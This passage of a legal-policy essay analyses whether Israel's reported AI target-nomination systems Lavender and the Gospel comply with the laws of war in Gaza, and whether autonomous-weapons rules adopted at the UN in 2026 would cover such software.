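Schmitt also argues that in some circumstances an army might violate its duty by *not* using such systems. This makes sense if the software finds a report that an analyst would have missed, for example that a suspect's phone now belongs to his brother. The argument does not justify an officer using the software without reading the reports.

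The meaning of "feasible" may also change as armies get used to the software. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock says that commanders must use discretion to apply such open terms, and that AI can shape this discretion. If other officers spend 20 seconds on each name, an officer who asks for an hour may start to look unreasonable.

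### Membership of an armed group

The army's decision to target every member of Hamas's armed wing, regardless of rank, was not unlawful in itself. An army may attack members of an organised armed group even when they are not fighting, much as it may attack soldiers asleep in barracks. The IDF says its procedure allows attacks on people identified as members of such a group and on others who directly participate in hostilities.

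Lawyers disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group. The ICRC includes only people whose continuing role is to fight, which would leave out the armed wing's cooks and accountants. Some governments, including that of the United States, take a broader view. On either view, working for the Hamas-run government does not make a rescue worker a lawful target.

The labels in Lavender's training data therefore matter legally as well as technically. Emelie Andersin, a researcher at Leiden University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that expanding the category of "Hamas operative" undermines the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Human Rights Watch notes that the army has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and warns that similarly broad definitions would bias a program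 trained on them.

In Opinio Juris, Christopher Elliott imagines a model that marks every man of fighting age who has a connection to Hamas's political, military or administrative bodies. He writes that killing someone solely because the model marked him would be "reckless and undeniably criminal".

### A fixed number of civilian deaths

An attacker has to judge proportionality separately for each attack. Suppose one junior fighter launches rockets every night and another guards an empty warehouse, and killing either at home would also kill 15 neighbours. The first strike might conceivably be lawful, while the second would be very hard to defend. An order that allows 15 civilian deaths for any "junior operative" treats the two men alike.

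An army can lawfully set a threshold of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must approve a strike, or above which no officer may approve one. It must still judge whether each strike below the threshold is proportionate. The Israeli army denies using a threshold in place of that judgement. If A. was right that proportionality "did not exist" in practice, officers were failing to make a judgement the law requires, although some of the strikes may have been proportionate anyway.

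A fixed limit also does not account for the chance that the bomb will miss the fighter. In the earlier invented example, the right man was at home in only 73% of strikes. That reduces the expected military advantage by more than a quarter, but the family in the house may be killed either way.

Problems with the army's method of estimating civilian deaths do not automatically make a strike unlawful. Cox, the former American military lawyer who replied to Elliott, says that a formal collateral estimate is a tool for complying with the law and that soldiers defending troops under attack do not need one. An officer can break the army's procedure without breaking the law. But an officer who hears six people in a house can break the law by relying on software that estimates two, even if he follows the procedure, because proportionality depends on the harm he expects from the information he has.

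### Bombing men at home

Human Rights Watch accepts that the law allows attacks on military commanders and other lawful targets in their homes, but says it is not clear that the army considered whether the civilian harm was disproportionate. A fighter who sleeps in a house does not normally make it a military objective, so the attacker must count both the damage to the house and the deaths of the other residents as civilian harm.

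Attackers must also choose methods that reduce harm to civilians as far as feasible. Wolf observes that attacking a man at home would appear to maximise that harm. Andersin doubts that an army can reconcile a system designed to find people at home with the law's three basic rules.

The army might be able to justify bombing a fighter at home if he spent the rest of his time in tunnels and could be found nowhere else. But someone would have had to consider the alternatives, and A. said that officers bombed homes "as a first option". Precision bombs were in short supply, and armies do not have to use their best weapon every time. But if the only cheap option is a bomb that will destroy three families' homes, the officer may have to wait or let the man go.

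Human Rights Watch says the law does not recognise "power targets", so the expected shock to the public cannot justify an attack on a high-rise. The army would need a military objective in the building, and half a floor used by Hamas might provide one. It would still have to justify the harm to everyone living on the other floors.

### Was the harm built into the system?

In the paper *Automating civilian harm* (June 2026), Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak find that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law. They discuss the paper in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. In the German version, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), they call for such systems to be shut down immediately.

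Woodcock says in the interview that everyone who scores above the threshold "becomes a target for military strikes". If the army did work this way, "systematic" is the right word, because the violation would be part of the procedure. The army says an analyst has to examine the evidence first, in which case a score alone would not make someone a target.

The phrase "pre-programmed" is harder to justify, because not every honest and reasonable mistake is unlawful. Andersin's narrower claim is easier to defend. She argues that if the army could foresee civilian deaths and had no way to detect the errors, its decision to keep using the flawed system was unlawful.

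Schmitt says there is "nothing inherently unlawful" about either tool. He finds criticism of the 20-second review "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context", because other officers act afterwards. But he finds it "especially troubling" that analysts reportedly accept the output without further assessment. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses the systems.

Schmitt adopted the army's description of Lavender as a database with no predictive function. The press later reported that it scored suspects. Those reports undermine the description but not his view of the law, which would also apply to a scoring program.

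The Israeli scholars Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, call the practice "alarming" if the reports are accurate. They see no legal justification for software that targets people without human involvement, because the law measures conduct against what a reasonable military commander would do. Their defence of the army depends on the "target room", where lawyers, operational advisers and senior intelligence officers review each proposal. Mimran writes in a later *JUSTICE* article that the lawyers verify factual claims as well as the legality of the attack. If the lawyers verified each man's membership, B.'s brief check would matter much less.

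Elliott doubts that the lawyers had enough time. He guesses that about ten were on duty at once in the first week, when by his count the army was attacking 36 targets an hour. That would leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is not long to check the intelligence, the plan and the law. Cox answers that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file. He is right, but the fewer files the lawyers review, the less the target room can make up for a cursory earlier check.

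Even if general assessments of the army are fair, some units could still have accepted names without checking them. *What's Legally Allowed in War* describes a report by the military-law scholar Geoffrey Corn and a group of retired American generals, which found that the army's efforts to reduce civilian risk showed "a good-faith commitment" to the law. JINSA, a pro-Israel security group in Washington, sponsored their trip. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says US officials told her that Israel had not broken the law but was moving towards more autonomous processes.

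Mais Qandeel, a lawyer at Örebro University in Sweden, sees a violation earlier, when the data is collected. She argues in the university's *AI and surveillance contribute to attacks on civilians* that mass surveillance of Gaza's civilians is neither proportionate nor militarily necessary. Her argument would apply even if analysts spent hours checking every name. Human Rights Watch also says the surveillance appears to violate the right to privacy, but acknowledges that what counts as arbitrary interference may differ in wartime.

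### The law applied to both accounts

| Duty | If the officers are right | If the army is right |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the man is a fighter | Probably violated. Being male is not evidence of membership, and a better check looks feasible. | Met, if the analyst's examination was thorough |
| Treat him as a civilian if in doubt | Probably violated for names that nobody examined, especially those near the threshold | Met, if officers rejected doubtful names |
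| Weigh the civilian harm of each strike | Violated where officers only compared an estimate with a fixed limit | Met as a matter of procedure, though a commander could still misjudge a strike |
| Choose a time, place and weapon that reduce the harm | Probably violated where officers bombed homes without considering alternatives | Depends on what planners considered in each case |

The word "probably" is needed because outsiders don't know what happened in the later stages. Even if B. checked only that the target was male, the duty to verify would be met if another officer then examined the evidence. The sources say that under the blanket permission, no officer was required to do so. Whether that permission existed is therefore the most important disputed fact for a finding of systematic violations. Without it, the evidence would show violations only in particular units, and others, such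 as those that insisted on hearing a man discuss his role in Hamas, may have complied.

Schmitt notes that a state is responsible for its soldiers' conduct even when they exceed their authority. The army's argument that relying on Lavender alone would breach its protocols could therefore help a senior commander accused of ordering soldiers to do so, but it would not clear Israel of responsibility as a state.

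### Why one strike at a time is not enough

Investigators usually judge a strike by what the people responsible could reasonably have known at the time. If the army killed a man by mistake, but he had a high score and a male voice and the estimate of civilian deaths was within the limit, investigators might conclude that the officers made a reasonable mistake and close the case. They could do the same for 100 such men without noticing that the army had expected about 100 mistakes in every 1,000 names.

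An excusable error can also become culpable if it keeps happening. If software predicts five civilian deaths and there are ten, the officer may have been unlucky. If this happens in strike after strike, commanders have good reason to stop trusting the software. But they would discover the problem only by counting the dead and comparing the results with the estimates, which officers told The New York Times the army rarely tried to do.

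The software can make such investigations harder. Mimran, Dahan and two colleagues warn in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) that AI systems' inability to explain their output may affect a state's duty to investigate alleged violations. They add that accountability for battlefield mistakes is "virtually nonexistent" even without AI.

The rule on proportionality applies to each attack and sets no limit for a whole campaign, so it may not cover some of the total harm. Thousands of strikes could each pass the test and together kill an enormous number of civilians. A separate body of law governs when and how far a state may resort to force. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) warns that software built to advise on particular targets may not fully account for that wider question.

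A legal review before an army starts using a tool could examine the whole method, including its expected errors. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires such reviews of new weapons and other means of warfare. Mimran and Dahan argue that Lavender and the Gospel should undergo one, though Israel is not bound by the treaty and lawyers disagree about whether the requirement is customary law. A system that changes as often as Colonel Yoav's did in 2021 would need more than one review.

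### Court cases and complaints

The best-known international cases concern the war as a whole. South Africa filed its case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023 under the Genocide Convention. The court's jurisdiction in that case covers only genocide, so it could reach a verdict without deciding whether a 20-second approval satisfied the duty to verify a target.

In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The charges mainly concerned starvation and the denial of essential supplies. The judges said the prosecution's material allowed them to make findings about deliberate attacks against civilians in only two incidents. Their public announcement did not mention targeting software.

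Other bodies have dealt with the software more directly, but they have less power. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* cites an April 2024 statement in which UN experts, who cannot put anyone on trial, deplored the purported use of AI to destroy homes in Gaza and called for reparations. Human Rights Watch notified Israel's privacy regulator that the army had published Gaza residents' personal data on its evacuation website, but that complaint did not concern any strike.

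Human Rights Watch says that attacks based on the systems' recommendations "without sufficient scrutiny or any additional information" could amount to war crimes if they harmed civilians. A prosecutor would have to prove what a particular person knew and intended. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court's founding treaty generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who allowed officers to adopt a list he knew was 10% wrong could expect civilians to be among the targets, but his lawyers would answer that he thought each man on the list was probably a fighter.

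## Would proposed rules on autonomous weapons cover systems like these?

The proposals, as they stood in December 2026, would probably not cover Lavender and the Gospel. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but the talks concern weapons that choose a target and attack it. Lavender and the Gospel only nominate targets, so they may fall outside any resulting treaty no matter how little their users check the nominations. SIPRI described this gap in an essay on the talks and gave Israel's reported use of decision-support software in Gaza as an example.

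The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without saying whether it would be a binding treaty.

### The definition of September 2026

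The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, which the lawyer Aurel Sari analyses in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), contains a definition that all of them accepted. As recently as March, the Congressional Research Service could write that no agreed definition existed. The new one is a working description that states may still revise. Applied to the Israeli systems, it gives these results:

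| Words of the definition | Lavender | The Gospel |
|---|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | Not by itself. Arguably yes, if the tracking software and the aircraft count as parts of the same system. | Not by itself. Arguably yes, together with the aircraft. |
| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | It identifies people and, if the officers are right, selects them. It does not attack them. | It identifies objects. The army says analysts select them. It does not attack them. |
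| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Yes, for the strikes that follow | Yes, when people are in the building |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | No. An officer accepts the name, and a crew releases the bomb. | No. An analyst, a commander and a crew all act. |

Because the definition uses "and", it covers only systems that identify, select and engage a target. Software that only identifies and selects targets is outside it.

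*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) describes selection as a long process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates. Sari expects autonomous weapons to do only the last part for the foreseeable future, such as matching an object against a profile that somebody has already chosen. By the officers' account, Lavender did a much larger part of the process, narrowing 2.3 million people to 37,000. Yet the definition covers a munition that recognises the shape of a tank and leaves out Lavender. Sari separates the two because an autonomous weapon applies force itself, so the law on weapons applies to it.

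The adopted wording makes it easier for critics to treat Lavender, the tracking software and the aircraft as one system. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon could not work without them. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, the components only have to operate together. The group's chair said the change made no real difference, but Sari doubts this. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may check it, and any of several weapons may attack it.

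Even if critics count the parts as one system, it doesn't meet the last clause of the definition, because the aircrew intervenes. The wording has also become less favorable to the critics' case. The July 2024 draft covered weapons that needed "only nominal human input", but the main sentence of the adopted definition has no such wording.

The chair did accept part of their reasoning when he stated his understanding of the paragraph for the record, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. He distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked themselves, such as a particular military formation, and a category within which the system works out what to attack. In his reading, a weapon can still fall within the definition if people choose only the category. Officers who adopted everyone above a threshold as targets were doing something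 similar, except that they had a list of names before any strike. But the chair's distinction matters only for a weapon that attacks without human intervention, and it does not show that Lavender was such a weapon.

He also recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, so an army could not keep a weapon outside the definition by promising that an officer would always approve its attacks. The Israeli army reportedly rejected a proposal to send the highest-scoring objects straight to the aircraft. If an army sent such a list to armed drones that could attack without an operator, the combination would fit the definition even if officers approved every strike. Sari thinks that sensors and software feeding such a weapon might then need a legal review as parts of it. Whether the definition covered the Gospel could therefore depend on what the army had connected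 it to, even if the software itself had not changed.

### What the experts removed, and what the November conference decided

The definition only determines which systems the rules apply to, and the rules became weaker before the experts adopted them. In August 2026, ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the draft, neither of which the experts adopted. One would have banned autonomous weapons that target people. The other would have limited the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. If similar rules applied to nomination software, the first would rule out Lavender's reported purpose and the second would rule out family homes as targets.

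They also cut requirements from the draft. At a preparatory meeting a week later, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, delegates from Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted the loss of passages on whether a system is predictable, reliable and traceable. Traceability bears most directly on Lavender, since the reports given to Israeli commanders reportedly did not show which findings came from an algorithm. The adopted text still affirms that using such weapons requires control and human judgement, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The ICRC's delegate welcomed this but called the lack of specific operational guidance a missed opportunity.

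The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At about 2:00 on the last morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By 3:30 they were gone, and the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

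JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement does not settle whether future measures will be legally binding. The failure makes little immediate difference to Lavender, because a treaty based on paragraph 25 would not have covered it. But negotiations would have given states a chance to widen the text, which any one state can now block.

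### Other routes

The UN General Assembly has 193 members and can act by a two-thirds majority, so no single state can block it. It has dealt with autonomous weapons and military AI separately. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, and a second resolution on them in 2024 led to consultations. These resolutions cover much the same subject as the Geneva talks, so they have the same gap.

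The resolutions on military AI are wider in scope. Resolution 79/239, adopted on 24 December 2024, asked for views on military uses of AI in general, and the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises governments' replies. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing. Campaigners have used this process to raise the Israeli systems. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* cites Lavender and the Gospel as tools of particular concern and says that international discussions have not dealt adequately with such software. But these resolutions are only recommendations, and so far they have mostly set up discussions.

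The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has given the most specific advice. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns that a person who launches an attack solely on the basis of such software's output is "effectively serving as a human rubber stamp", which is nearly how B. described himself. The ICRC says that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful, considering all the information reasonably available. It wants armies to conduct legal reviews of decision-support software that affects how they use weapons, and warns that training data can quickly lose its value once a war begins. That warning fits the worry that displacement made Lavender's pre-war clues misleading.

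The ICRC does not ask states to treat this software as an autonomous weapon. It starts from existing law and suggests further rules or guidance where a particular use needs them. Its recommendations are not binding, but it says the law already requires the central one, that humans must make the legal judgement.

REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands began in 2023, also covers decision-support software. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for REAIM's expert commission, is about such software and the commanders who use it. REAIM is open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments, but it cannot make law. The United States also launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, which states join voluntarily.

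| Route | Does it reach software that only nominates? | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' text of September 2026 | Only as part of a combination that can attack without a human | No |
| The instrument that the November conference agreed to elaborate | Probably not, if it keeps the same definition | Undecided |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | No | No |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Yes | No |
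| Red Cross recommendations on decision support | Yes | No, though they partly restate existing law |
| REAIM | Yes | No |
| The US-led declaration | Yes, as a military use of AI | No |

None of the measures that clearly cover software for recommending targets is binding. National policy can also leave out such software. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, does not cover it, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

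### Should a treaty cover them?

The pressure to cover nomination software comes mainly from campaigners and scholars. In a submission published by the Asser Institute, several academics who work on military AI argue that the experts' exclusive focus on autonomous weapons leaves a regulatory gap for decision-support systems. After the November conference, the director of Stop Killer Robots warned about technology that armies already use, including "AI in the targeting cycle". Another argument, a practical one, is that if a treaty's coverage depends only on the last step before an attack, an army can avoid it by having an officer click on each name.

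The delegates who spoke in September argued much more about whether to start negotiating than about decision support. Some supporters of a treaty have good reason to keep it narrow. SIPRI warns that including decision-support software could reopen the definition and send the experts "back to square one". The experts had needed three years and 30 days of formal meetings to agree on their text. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to use that text as the basis for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

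The November result weakens the case for a narrow text but doesn't refute it. Leaving out decision-support software may have helped the experts agree on a definition, but it did not persuade Russia or the United States to accept treaty negotiations. A wider text would probably not have persuaded them either. A separate instrument on decision support might be more sensible, since states could work on it without reopening the definition of a weapon.

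Other governments think existing law is enough, or nearly enough. Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Turkey stated for the record that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no standard beyond existing law.

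The American delegate was more positive about the experts' work, praising the definition for describing what distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons. The delegate asked for several more years to work out in detail how existing law applies. That position allows for technical guidance, but not obviously for new prohibitions.

Israel's delegate said that the convention was the most appropriate forum and that Israel was ready to continue the discussion under a new mandate. The delegate stressed that the report did not prejudge what kind of instrument might follow, and did not mention decision-support software. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel with Russia and the United States as opponents of a binding treaty. Israel benefits from a definition that leaves out Lavender, but so does any state that uses software to recommend targets,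 including the United States.

The argument from existing law is strong but limited. The duty to verify targets already covers careless approval, but it is vague, and nobody has to record what an officer looked at. More detailed rules could make a violation much easier to prove.

### Twenty seconds under a new rule

Suppose a treaty did cover nomination software and required "context-appropriate human judgement", a phrase close to one in an earlier draft of the experts' text. Would an officer like B. comply if he received a name, heard a man's voice and accepted the nomination in 20 seconds?

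A lawyer for the army could say yes. The context includes a war that had just begun, a sample in which 90% of the names were right, and a commander who would look at the strike later. On this view, many people shared the judgement and B. supplied only part of it. Turkey's position would help the lawyer, because Turkey reads the experts' text as not requiring constant direct human control at every phase.

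A critic could use the same phrase to reach the opposite answer. The man was at home, perhaps with his family, the bomb would not fall for hours, and one name in ten in the same sample had been wrong. These facts call for more judgement than usual, and B. did not judge whether the man was a fighter.

A minimum review time would be a poor remedy, since 20 seconds may be enough to check a target such as a rocket launcher. But "context-appropriate" lets whoever applies the rule decide how much judgement is enough. A usable rule would have to specify what must be judged. For instance, it could require that before a person becomes a target, a named officer examine and record evidence, other than the software's score, that the person is a lawful target.

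B. would fail this test. The units that waited to hear a man discuss his role in Hamas would pass, however quickly they worked. The officer in *NAZA* who listened to families before approving the strikes might also pass, if somebody had good evidence against the men he was targeting. The rule would not protect those families, who depend on the separate limits on civilian harm.

The rule would, however, change who is accountable for a list like Lavender's. A commander would violate it as soon as they gave general permission to adopt the names without examining them, so an investigator could start with the commander instead of the officer using the system.
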